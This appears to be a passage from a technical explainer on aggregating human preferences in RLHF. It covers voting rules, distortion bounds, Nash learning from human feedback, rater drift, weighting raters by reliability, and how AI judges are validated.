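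The ranking also depends on which answers the developer includes. Without the long answer, the short one wins 60:40. Adding near-copies of the long answer would increase the medium answer's lead, since it beats every copy. Language models often produce many versions of the same answer, so Halpern and colleagues consider this a particular risk for reward models.

Even routine data cleaning can change which answer wins. Developers who keep only the majority's choice for each pair are using a different voting rule, Copeland's rule, which scores each answer by how many majority contests it wins. The short answer wins both of its contests, so it would now get the highest score.

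Raters who understood the system could manipulate it. If the 60% who like short answers voted for the long answer over the medium one, against their real preference, the medium answer's Borda count would fall from 70% to 40% and the short one would win. Few hired raters have a reason to do this, but people who vote on a public website might.

Siththaranjan and colleagues show that the Borda count and average benefit rank answers the same way if hidden context adds the same kind of random variation to every answer's value. Some careless rating may meet this condition, but income doesn't because it affects the value of the grant information far more than the value of most other content.

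They also prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average benefit from comparisons alone, even with unlimited votes. In the college example, suppose low-income students gained only 2 from the grant information instead of 10. Its average benefit would be 0.4, so the other content would be better for students on average. The votes would still split 80:20, so collecting more of them wouldn't show whether the gain was 2 or 10.

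Asking students for numbers instead of votes could help, because a model fitted by least squares to accurate reports of each student's gain would learn the average gain. But people use rating scales differently, and a high-income student who wanted more essay tips could exaggerate and report a gain of 10 from them.

These results describe an ideal reward model with unlimited data and a separate score for every answer. Real reward models score all answers with the same parameters, which can make the combined result worse than that of any ordinary voting rule. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* reports that Bradley-Terry models fail basic tests of fair voting. Halpern and colleagues describe one such failure in a simple type of reward model, which can score one answer below another even when every rater prefers the first. Training fits a single set of parameters to all the comparisons,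 and the best overall fit may get the unanimous pair wrong.

### How much benefit can comparisons lose?

In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) measure how much average benefit a training method can lose. They define the method's distortion as the worst-case ratio of the highest average benefit any permitted model could achieve to the average benefit the trained model achieves. A distortion of 1 means nothing is lost, and a distortion of 2 means users might get only half of the possible benefit.

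They assume that each person's benefit from an answer lies between 0 and 1, and that votes follow the Bradley-Terry formula with each person's own benefits in place of shared scores. The formula's steadiness $k$ is the same for everyone.

People who care little about the difference between the answers vote almost at random when $k$ is low, but when $k$ is high, almost everyone votes for the answer that benefits them more, however small the difference.

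In the college example, low-income students gain 1 from the grant information, on a scale from 0 to 1, and high-income students gain 0.1 from the other content. With $k = 5$, low-income students vote for the grant information 99% of the time, but high-income students vote for the other content only 62% of the time. The overall vote is therefore almost exactly 50:50, although the grant information is worth 2.5 times as much as the other content on average.

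Some inconsistency in people's votes is useful here, because it shows that the high-income students don't care much. But it isn't enough to identify the better answer. Gölz and colleagues use a similar population to prove that, if each person votes only once, no method can guarantee a distortion below

$$\frac{k}{2} \cdot \frac{1 + e^{-k}}{1 - e^{-k}}.$$

In the proof, many answers tie in the votes but only one of them has the high average benefit, so no method can do better than guessing.

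| $k$ | Votes for the other content | Lowest distortion any method can guarantee | Upper limit for standard training without a penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 50% | 2.53 | 6.42 |
| 20 | 70% | 10 | 100 |

The last column is the square of the one before. Gölz and colleagues prove that it is an upper limit on the distortion of standard RLHF when nothing holds the model near its starting point. They also prove that RLHF's distortion grows at least in proportion to $k$, which is about twice the lowest possible distortion when $k$ is large. The same results apply to leaderboards such as Arena's, where the top model could be much less useful on average than one ranked below it.

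An alternative called Nash learning from human feedback reaches the lowest possible distortion. It treats training as a game between two models, in which each is rewarded when people prefer its answers to the other's. The goal is a model that no permitted opponent can beat on average. If three answers beat each other in a circle, as in rock-paper-scissors, the model gives each of them some of the time. In the necklace example, it always gives the short answer, because that answer beats each of the others 60:40.

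This guarantee covers the worst case and doesn't ensure that the game-based method finds the best answer. If the college vote splits 80:20, the method will always choose the other content, as unconstrained standard training would.

Gölz and colleagues show that when training penalises movement away from the starting model, the distortion of standard training can grow exponentially with $k$, while the game-based method keeps its guarantee. In their example, raters mostly compare answers A and B with a third answer, C. The starting model almost never writes C, and the penalty stops training from making it common, so the model has to choose between A and B, which raters seldom compared directly. A tiny minority who love B can give it a slightly better record against C, so training favours B even though A has a far higher average benefit.

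In this example, the answers raters see are very different from those the starting model writes. *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* (Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, 2026), a reply that shares one author with the original paper, argues that this mismatch causes the exponential loss. It studies RLHF with reward clipping, which limits how extreme the scores can be. In a representative case, distortion grows roughly in proportion to $kB$, where $B$ is the largest log-ratio between how often raters see an answer and how often the starting model writes it. If raters see some answer 100 times as often as the model writes it, $B$ is at least 4.6. When there is no mismatch, a case the original paper left open, the distortion of standard training is within a constant factor of the lowest possible.

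The reply is reassuring for developers who collect votes on their own model's answers, but less so for those who reuse votes on other models' answers, as NVIDIA did with votes from Arena. *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* nevertheless describes the loss as fairly moderate unless the mismatch is extreme. A constant factor can also matter in practice, since a distortion of 5 instead of 2.5 would halve the benefit users are guaranteed.

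Both papers take average benefit as the goal, which some people would reject. Halpern and colleagues compare an answer that gives everyone a benefit of 2 with one that gives half of people 3 and the other half 1. The averages are equal, but someone who cares about equality would choose the first answer. A single vote per person isn't enough to make that choice, because it can't distinguish indifference from sharp division, but two comparisons per person are enough under certain conditions. Asking each rater more questions can therefore be more useful than hiring more raters, though the developer must still decide how much equality matters.

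### Ways to handle the conflict

The main responses would treat the college students differently, and each requires different information.

| Response | What the developer needs | What happens to the grant information |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the majority | Votes | Rarely appears |
| Maximise average benefit | The size of each person's gain | Everyone sees it |
| Separate results by group | Votes and incomes | The company learns that low-income students want it |
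| Personalise the model | Something about each user | Students who seem to need it see it |
| Predict a distribution of scores | Votes on many answers | Rarely appears, perhaps with a warning that students are split |
| Apply a written standard | A body with authority to write one | Depends on the standard |

Following the majority is simple, but it ignores how much people gain or lose. As in the silver example, strong optimisation also exaggerates the majority's lead. If the starting model mentions the grant half the time, training on the 80:20 vote at optimisation strength 5 reduces this to about 0.1%. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) calls the extreme form of this effect "preference collapse" and proposes a different penalty that keeps the model's answers in proportion to people's preferences. The chatbot would then mention the grant 20% of the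 time, but at random, so most low-income students still wouldn't see the information and some high-income students would.

Maximising average benefit solves the college example only because the example includes the size of each student's gain. In practice, nobody can measure whether one person's gain is ten times another's. The average can also give a few people too much power. If 1% of users care more than a hundred times as much as everyone else, they outweigh the other 99%. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

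Developers can report results by group without a common scale. Bean and colleagues recommend that developers describe their raters and check for meaningful differences between groups. Developers can also give different groups different answers. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) extends the game-based method so that its guarantee holds within each of several overlapping groups, using one comparison per person.

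The test of the new method used ratings of four coffees from 3,369 people, grouped by age, expertise, gender and other traits. In the group that each method served worst, distortion averaged 1.08 with the new method, 1.12 with coffees chosen at random and 1.28 with the ordinary game-based method. Methods that learned a single policy for everyone raised the average benefit across the population but lowered it for several groups.

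This approach requires someone to name the groups in advance. If the company doesn't record income, it can't protect low-income students this way. Covering small groups also requires much more data in total. Some researchers instead cluster raters by how they vote, but those clusters may not match the groups anyone is worried about. Separate results for each group also don't settle what to do when groups want incompatible things from the same model.

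Personalisation avoids fixed groups by estimating what each user wants. Halpern and colleagues describe methods that learn a few common patterns of preference from everyone, then use a handful of ratings to work out which mixture fits a new user. This may be the best approach for matters of taste, such as the length of the necklace answer, because giving one person a short answer doesn't affect anyone else.

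The strongest objection is that people don't always benefit from getting what they like. Halpern and colleagues note concerns that personalised models could narrow what people read and reinforce their existing views. A low-income student who has never heard of the Pell Grant might show no interest in financial aid, so a chatbot trained on this student's ratings would leave the grant out. When a request affects someone else, as when a user wants help harassing a neighbour, the user's preferences shouldn't be the only ones that count.

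Reward models that predict a distribution of scores can also help a developer choose between answers that divide raters. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained such models on the HH dataset, in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. They then tested reward models on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a language model into misbehaving. A standard model trained on all the votes preferred a harmful answer to a safe one 25.1% of the time. A model that predicted distributions preferred the harmful answer 32.1% of the time when they ranked answers by average predicted score, but only 13.4% when they ranked them by the bottom 1% of their predicted scores. Its accuracy at judging helpfulness on harmless prompts stayed at 66.2%, close to the standard model's 68.2%.

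However, the distribution doesn't determine how to rank the answers. Ranking by the bottom 1% gives a small minority a veto, which may be sensible for instructions on making a weapon but could also suppress accurate information about contraception if 2% of raters strongly objected to it. Distributions also can't recover the strength of preferences from votes that don't contain it. If each answer's scores follow a normal distribution, an average gap of 0.84 with a standard deviation of 1 predicts an 80:20 split, and so does a gap of 8.4 with a standard deviation of 10. In both cases the other content has the higher average.

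With a written standard, raters no longer make the decision. In Constitutional AI, a method from Anthropic, a language model judges answers against a list of written principles. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes a push to replace RLHF with such approaches, although Anthropic's researchers continued to explore RLHF. If an accountable body writes the standard, people can read it, object to it and ask for changes, which is much harder with a voting rule that nobody chose.

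But the people who write the standard also have conflicting values, and Halpern and colleagues point out that a constitution also combines preferences, in this case about principles. Someone must also use discretion when the principles conflict. Suppose the college company's rule is to mention financial aid whenever a student asks about costs. The rule doesn't cover a student who asks only for help with an essay but mentions that their family can't afford the application fee. Raters or an AI judge will decide such cases if the body doesn't.

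## How can drift be detected and corrected without an answer key?

Ratings can drift even after a developer has decided what to measure and whose judgement counts. Without ground truth, the developer can check whether ratings change and whether they are consistent, but not whether they are correct. When the average for the unchanged necklace answer falls from 3.4 to 2.9, for example, the developer can see the change, but re-rating the answer won't show which average is closer to the right score.

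In their study of the AI job interviewer, Zhang and Esposito accept that they could measure how much stricter one reviewer was than the other, but could not determine which reviewer was right about the agent.

### A design that separates the causes

Most of the information needed to explain a changed rating cannot be recovered later, so developers have to plan how to collect it before rating starts.

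| Feature of the design | What it helps to show |
|---|---|
| Frozen references in every batch | Whether unchanged outputs now get different ratings |
| Some items repeated to the same rater in a later batch | How much one person wavers, and whether they have become stricter |
| Some items given to two raters in every batch | How much raters differ in strictness |
| Random order and random assignment | That tiredness or harder items don't explain a difference |
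| Stored rater identifiers and dates | Whether the rater pool changed |
| A forced choice recorded apart from an acceptability verdict | Whether preferences or thresholds moved |

A frozen reference is an unchanged model or a saved answer that raters judge again in each period. Arena had frozen models by accident because it kept showing old ones. Chen and colleagues point out that these models still answer new prompts, so a saved prompt and answer would be a stricter reference.

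Speech researchers have tried re-rating saved outputs. In *How do Voices from Past Speech Synthesis Challenges Compare Today?*, Cooper and Yamagishi (2021) combined samples from many years of competitions in one large listening test. Within each competition, the systems' new scores correlated strongly with their original ones, so listeners still ranked the systems in much the same way. However, the correlation would be just as strong if every score had fallen by the same amount.

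A frozen reference's score also depends on what raters judge alongside it. *Investigating Range-Equalizing Bias in Mean Opinion Score Ratings of Synthesized Speech* (2023) describes a series of listening tests, each limited to better systems than the last. A system's average score could drop by up to about one point when it was rated alongside better systems. The lowest-ranked systems in each test lost the most, while some of the best gained slightly. A chatbot answer from 2023 hidden among answers from 2026 would probably score lower for the same reason. Developers could reduce this problem by also having people rate a fixed set of old answers separately, so that each is always judged alongside the same others.

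Raters join and leave over time, so their work needs to overlap. Zhang and Esposito recommend giving part of every batch to two raters and having at least one rater who works on every batch. They also found a single correction per rater isn't enough. Their stricter reviewer scored the agent's response time 1.40 standard deviations lower than the other reviewer did, but its conversation structure only 0.13 lower. The stricter reviewer also flagged critical failures in fewer recordings, 2.0% compared with the other reviewer's 5.0%. The two mostly agreed about events, such as whether the video froze, and disagreed about matters of degree, such as how long a pause is too long.

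The gap between the reviewers also varied from 0.53 to 0.90 standard deviations across batches. Exam researchers face the same difficulty. *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (2026) criticises common statistical models of marking for assuming that a rater's strictness doesn't depend on the order in which they see the work.

If both reviewers had become stricter together, Zhang and Esposito couldn't have distinguished this from a decline in the agent. Adding some saved recordings to each batch would have helped. Their one check that didn't involve the reviewers was the number of support tickets. Tickets about interviews fell by about 10% a month relative to tickets about technical problems, which fits their finding that the agent improved. But this is evidence only of the direction of the change, because users may also have become less willing to complain.

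When a visitor to Arena presses "both are bad", the vote doesn't record which answer was less bad. The last feature in the table would fix this. Chen and colleagues suggest asking for a choice and a separate verdict on acceptability in every comparison. If 60% of visitors choose the short necklace answer in both January and December, but the share who find it acceptable falls from 80% to 70%, preferences have not changed and thresholds for acceptability have probably risen. However, a forced choice makes indifferent people pick at random, so it would help to let them add that they have no real preference.

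### Subtracting the shared shift

Suppose visitors reject a model's answers 20% of the time in spring and 26% of the time in autumn. Over the same months, rejections of the frozen references rise from 15% to 20%. The simplest correction subtracts one change from the other:

$$(26 - 20) - (20 - 15) = 1.$$

Five of the six points also appear in the references, so only one point is left to explain by a change in the model.

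That one-point change could easily be due to chance. If each of the four percentages comes from 2,000 independent votes, the corrected change has a standard error of about 1.8 points. Even with 20,000 votes each, the standard error is about 0.6 points. A correction can remove bias from the ratings but add noise, so a developer with few reference ratings may end up with a noise problem instead of a bias problem.

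The remaining percentage point also depends on the scale, because a rise in standards needn't raise every rejection rate by the same number of percentage points. The references' rejection rate rose by 0.35 in log-odds. The same shift would raise the model's rate from 20% to 26.2%, so on this scale the model did very slightly better than expected. The choice of scale matters less if the references start with about the same rejection rate as the model.

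Chen and colleagues tested the subtraction on eighteen unchanged models in Arena, each with at least 10,000 votes over at least four months. For each model, they estimated how much harsher votes had become in each month, using only pairs that didn't include that model. They then subtracted these estimates from the votes on the model's own pairs.

Before the correction, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by an average of 1.40 percentage points a month. Afterwards it rose by 0.19, so the correction removed about 86% of the trend. The number of models with a statistically significant increase dropped from seventeen to three, and one model had a significant decrease.

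The method assumes that the drift is shared across all kinds of task. If people become stricter about code but not about poems, a coding model will seem to decline even after the correction. Developers could use separate references for each kind of task, but they would need more ratings. The month effects also include other shared changes, such as harder prompts, so the amount subtracted doesn't measure only how far people's standards rose.

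All eighteen models were unchanged, so the test shows that the correction can remove a false decline, but not how well it would preserve a real one. A real decline in one model should remain after the subtraction. But if most of the reference models got worse in the same month, perhaps because the site had started to cut off long answers, the correction would hide their decline.

### Discounting old labels

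Training needs a different remedy, because the developer has to decide what to do with votes from earlier periods. One option is to give old votes less weight. Son, Bankes and colleagues (2025), in *Right Now, Wrong Then*, do this by changing the loss used in DPO to

$$-\sum_i \gamma^{a_i} \log \sigma(h_i).$$

Here $a_i$ is the age of vote $i$ in periods, and $h_i$ measures how strongly the model favours the answer the rater chose. The discount $\gamma$ is between 0 and 1. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a vote ten periods old counts 0.35 times as much as a new one. All the votes together then count for at most ten periods' worth of new votes, so discounting also makes the result noisier.

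Discounting older votes helps most after a sudden, recent change in preferences. If preferences change after 80 of 100 periods, only 20% of the votes reflect the new preferences. Multiplying each vote's weight by 0.95 for every period of age gives those votes about 65% of the total weight, so the model learns mostly from them.

The experiments date from 2024 and used Llama 2, now an older model. In one, Son and colleagues used one reward model to label the older pairs and another to label the newer ones. When the change came late and reversed most of the labels, the discounted method was up to 20 percentage points more accurate than DPO at predicting the new preferences. When it reversed 70% of the labels or fewer, the two methods performed about equally well. In another, survey opinions gradually shifted from those of the United States to those of Germany, Japan or Brazil. The discounted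 method stayed above 60% accuracy, compared with about 55% for the standard methods. Adding the date to each prompt made little difference.

The researchers simulated all the drift in these experiments by switching or blending sources of labels, and they gave the training pairs artificial dates, so nobody's preferences actually changed. The simulated changes were also much larger than those on Arena, where visitors in 2024 kept preferring the same models. A developer who discounted Arena's relative verdicts from that year would lose useful votes to correct very little drift. Discounting makes more sense for absolute verdicts, which did drift.

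The discount is also hard to choose. The theory behind the method derives it from a limit on how much preferences have changed in total, and assumes that the developer knows this limit. Frozen references could provide a rough estimate of it. But if all the scores have shifted by about the same amount, the developer could adjust them instead of discounting any. For example, if the references scored half a point lower in December than in January, adding half a point to the other December scores would put both months on the January standard at full weight.

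Discounting older votes also treats the newest ones as the best guide. This is reasonable if people's needs have changed, but if the contractor replaced its experienced raters last month, discounting would give the most weight to the worst votes.

### Weighting raters by reliability

A developer can also weight some raters more than others. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, 2026) estimates each rater's reliability without an answer key. It assumes that every pair has a hidden true preference, which can be a tie. The method estimates these preferences from the votes, measures how well each rater matches them, and uses the results to improve the estimates, repeating the process until they settle.

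A reliable rater can outvote several others. Suppose a rater who is right 90% of the time picks A, while two who are each right 60% of the time pick B. If A and B were equally likely at the start and the raters err independently, the odds in favour of A are

$$\frac{0.9}{0.1} \times \left(\frac{0.4}{0.6}\right)^2 = 4,$$

which means that A has an 80% chance of being the true preference. Huang and colleagues then drop the pairs they infer to be ties, and give less weight to pairs on which reliable raters disagree.

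They tested the method with DPO and two of its variants, SimPO and IPO, on models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The table shows length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval, a benchmark in which an AI judge compares a model's answers with those of a version of GPT-4. Each cell gives the win rate without reliability weighting, then with it.

| Training | Llama 3, MultiPref | Llama 3, HelpSteer2 | Qwen2.5, MultiPref | Qwen2.5, HelpSteer2 |
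|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.3 | 30.3 | 49.1 | 49.1 |
| DPO | 35.6 → 38.3 | 28.8 → 31.8 | 50.8 → 52.0 | 44.3 → 46.4 |
| SimPO | 60.5 → 63.3 | 28.6 → 40.3 | 73.1 → 80.1 | 31.0 → 38.5 |
| IPO | 42.0 → 42.9 | 38.7 → 38.8 | 54.6 → 55.8 | 47.6 → 48.2 |

Weighting raised all twelve win rates, although five of the gains were under two points. On Arena-Hard, another benchmark with an AI judge, it raised ten of twelve. Some of the largest gains came where ordinary training had produced very poor results. For Qwen on HelpSteer2, even the weighted versions scored below the model with no preference training.

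The HelpSteer2 results can't come from identifying reliable people. The public data don't include rater identifiers, so Huang and colleagues used each rating's position in the record instead. This meant treating about 1,000 contributors as six raters. They found consistent differences between the six positions, but these could reflect how the dataset orders its ratings.

The more serious worry is that the method could discount a minority whose preferences are consistent. For example, if 70% of raters always chose the shorter answer in a pair and 30% always chose the longer one, the method would start from the majority's votes and infer that the shorter answer is better. It would then give the other 30% a reliability near zero, although they never contradict themselves. With their votes discounted, a 70:30 split would look almost unanimous. The method would even count a minority rater's vote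 for the longer answer as evidence for the shorter one, because it would have estimated that this rater is usually wrong.

Real raters rarely fall into such clear groups. A rater might side with the minority on the half of the pairs where length matters, and with everyone else on the half where one answer contains an error. If the method allowed no ties, it would estimate this rater's reliability at 50% and ignore all their votes, including the correct ones about errors.

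Huang and colleagues say the hidden preference is meant only to summarise conflicting votes, not to impose a single correct answer. Their method is more cautious about divided pairs than one that counts every rater equally. The share treated as ties rises from 12% to 29% on MultiPref and from 12% to 32% on HelpSteer2. Dropping these pairs stops the majority from winning them, but it also removes the minority's preference from training. The study doesn't report whether raters with low reliability scores shared particular tastes or backgrounds, so it can't show how often the method suppresses a real minority's preferences.

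Weighting raters by how consistently they answer repeated items is fairer than weighting them by agreement with the majority, because it penalises random clicking but not a firm minority taste. Repeated items would not identify people who consistently misread the question, but adding a few items that contain factual errors could identify some of them. Two alternatives are training losses that correct for randomly flipped labels and models that predict a spread of scores, but neither method can separate a minority taste from a consistent mistake.

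### Would an AI judge hold still?

An AI judge with fixed weights, instructions and settings applies the same standard over time, while human raters may get tired or become used to better chatbots. Comparing the two could therefore help a developer detect drift. If people's ratings of a model fall while the AI judge's scores for the same answers stay level, the raters may have changed.

Many developers use judges that another company hosts, and those can change. *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) compared twelve AI judges on 977 Portuguese exam essays marked out of 1,000. It included five model version changes, and each shifted the average score by between 19 and 133 points. The largest change lowered the average, so the same students would have seemed to get worse. One provider also withdrew a judge partway through the study.

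Frozen references also work for AI judges. Zhang and Esposito recommend treating each version of an AI judge as a new rater and having the old and new versions score some of the same items before switching. Scoring the same 20 essays with both versions detected four of the five shifts at least 86% of the time. Detecting the smallest shift took about 100 essays.

A judge's standard can stay the same over time and still be wrong. In Sunkavalli's study, the most lenient judge scored the essays 219 points higher on average than the strictest. The judges' correlations with human scores were still all between 0.47 and 0.56, because correlation isn't affected by how strict a judge is overall. Asking a judge to score an essay several times made its average more stable but no more accurate.

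Correcting each judge's average against 100 human-scored essays reduced the typical error from 191 points to 160. Most of the error remained because judges and people disagreed about individual essays as well as about how strict to be. The human scores weren't a ground truth, so some of the error may be in those scores.

### Can a judge tell similar models apart?

Developers often need to choose between two similar versions of the same model. In *The Progress Illusion*, Xu, Gaur and colleagues (2025) tested whether AI judges are good enough for this. They compared the judges' rankings of models with Arena's, using Kendall's rank correlation. Ignoring ties, this is the share of model pairs that are in the same order in both rankings minus the share that are in opposite orders.

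AlpacaEval's correlation with human preferences was 0.86 across all the models, but only 0.19 among pairs of models less than two points apart on AlpacaEval. This means the judge agreed with people on about 60% of those pairs, when guessing would give 50%. Research papers typically report improvements of about two points on this benchmark, and five of the twelve gains in the table above are smaller than that.

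Part of the drop comes from noise in the human ranking. Models that are close on AlpacaEval will often be close on Arena too, where a few votes can change their order, so even a perfect judge would disagree with that ranking. The leaderboard also dates from May 2024, and newer judges may do better. But the result shows that a high overall correlation is poor evidence that a judge can pick the better of two similar checkpoints.

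High agreement with people can also hide mistakes on the cases that most need checking. *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models* (2026) compares AI and human checks of a test in which one sentence of each pair is supposed to be more acceptable. A panel of three AI judges agreed with the human majority on 94.9% of pairs, more than a panel of five people did (93.4%). But the AI panel questioned the official answer in only 1.7% of pairs, while human judgements failed to support it in 5.5%. Most official answers were sound, so a judge could reach high agreement with people by nearly always accepting them.

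### Validating a judge without gold labels

Developers usually validate an AI judge by comparing its ratings with human ones. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou et al., 2025) argues that this proves little if the human ratings are unsound. The paper traces how researchers have used SummEval, a popular set of human ratings of summaries. SummEval's raters judged fluency by whether individual sentences were well written and grammatical. One later study gave its AI judge a different definition of fluency, and another gave none. A judge could therefore agree with the human scores without measuring the same quality.

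Agreement can mislead even when everyone understands the criterion, because a person may find more than one rating reasonable. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) therefore proposes asking raters to mark every rating they consider reasonable, instead of making them pick one.

A joke could be toxic or harmless depending on who tells it. In a hypothetical group, 35% of people consider only "toxic" a reasonable label for the joke, 35% consider only "not toxic" reasonable, and 30% accept either. If the last group chooses "not toxic" whenever they have to pick, 35% of the forced choices will be "toxic". An AI judge with the same mix of views might choose "toxic" when unsure, which would raise the figure to 65%. The people and the AI judge would appear to disagree, although they differ only in how they handle uncertainty. You can't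 tell this from the forced choices alone, because many different mixes of views could produce the same 35%.

Guerdan and colleagues tested eight commercial AI models as judges on eleven rating tasks. The judge that agreed most with forced choices sometimes performed up to 30% worse than the one chosen by their own method. In a toxicity task, agreement with forced choices ranked the best judge seventh. The datasets didn't record which ratings people considered reasonable, so the researchers simulated this under a range of assumptions. The 30% is therefore an estimate of how large the problem could be, not of its usual size.

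They first recommend telling raters what to do when several ratings seem reasonable, for example by adding a clearly defined "maybe" or "tie" option. If that isn't possible, they suggest letting raters mark several options. For datasets that already contain forced choices, it can help to collect both forced-choice and multiple-option ratings on a small sample. In their experiments, about 100 items worked almost as well as a complete set. If only forced choices are available, they advise comparing the full distribution of human and AI ratings instead of the most common answer.

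This makes validation possible even when items have no single correct label, but it still relies on people. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) also relies on them. It estimates a judge's error rates on a small set of trusted labels and accounts for those errors in a statistical test. If a judge accepts 90% of the answers that people accept and 20% of those that people reject, and it accepts 69% of a model's answers, people would probably accept (0.69 − 0.20)/(0.90 − 0.20), or 70%. If people's standards have risen since they provided the trusted labels, this estimate reflects the old standard, and the developer would have to collect new labels to find out.

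### Which drift should developers keep?

Some drift reflects a real change in what people need. An answer without sources might have satisfied most users when chatbots couldn't search the web, but might frustrate them once they rely on chatbots for research. Subtracting the change in ratings of frozen reference answers would remove this frustration from the data, and the developer could wrongly conclude that users are as satisfied as before.

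Chen and colleagues acknowledge the objection and recommend reporting results by both a fixed standard and the current one. In the earlier example, the model's rejection rate would be 21% by the spring standard and 26% by the autumn standard. A developer can use the first figure to help decide whether an update made the model worse. The second is the share of answers users reject now, which matters more to a company deciding what to improve. Likewise, a model trained on scores adjusted to the 2023 standard would learn to satisfy the users of 2023 rather than current users.

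Rating the same saved answers again can't show how much of the drift reflects users' new needs. Their ratings could fall by the same amount because users expect more or because tired raters have become impatient. Developers would need other evidence, such as raters' reasons or whether people stop using the answers they reject. Reporting ratings with and without the correction at least lets readers see how much drift the developer chose to remove.

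Reference answers can also become outdated. A saved answer about the newest phone becomes wrong when another comes out, so raters may mark it down without having changed their standards. Developers can choose questions whose answers are less likely to change, and replace a few references at a time, keeping the old and new ones in use together for a time. But each replacement adds some error to the comparison with the first period. Consistent errors build up faster than random ones, as they do over repeated rounds of training.
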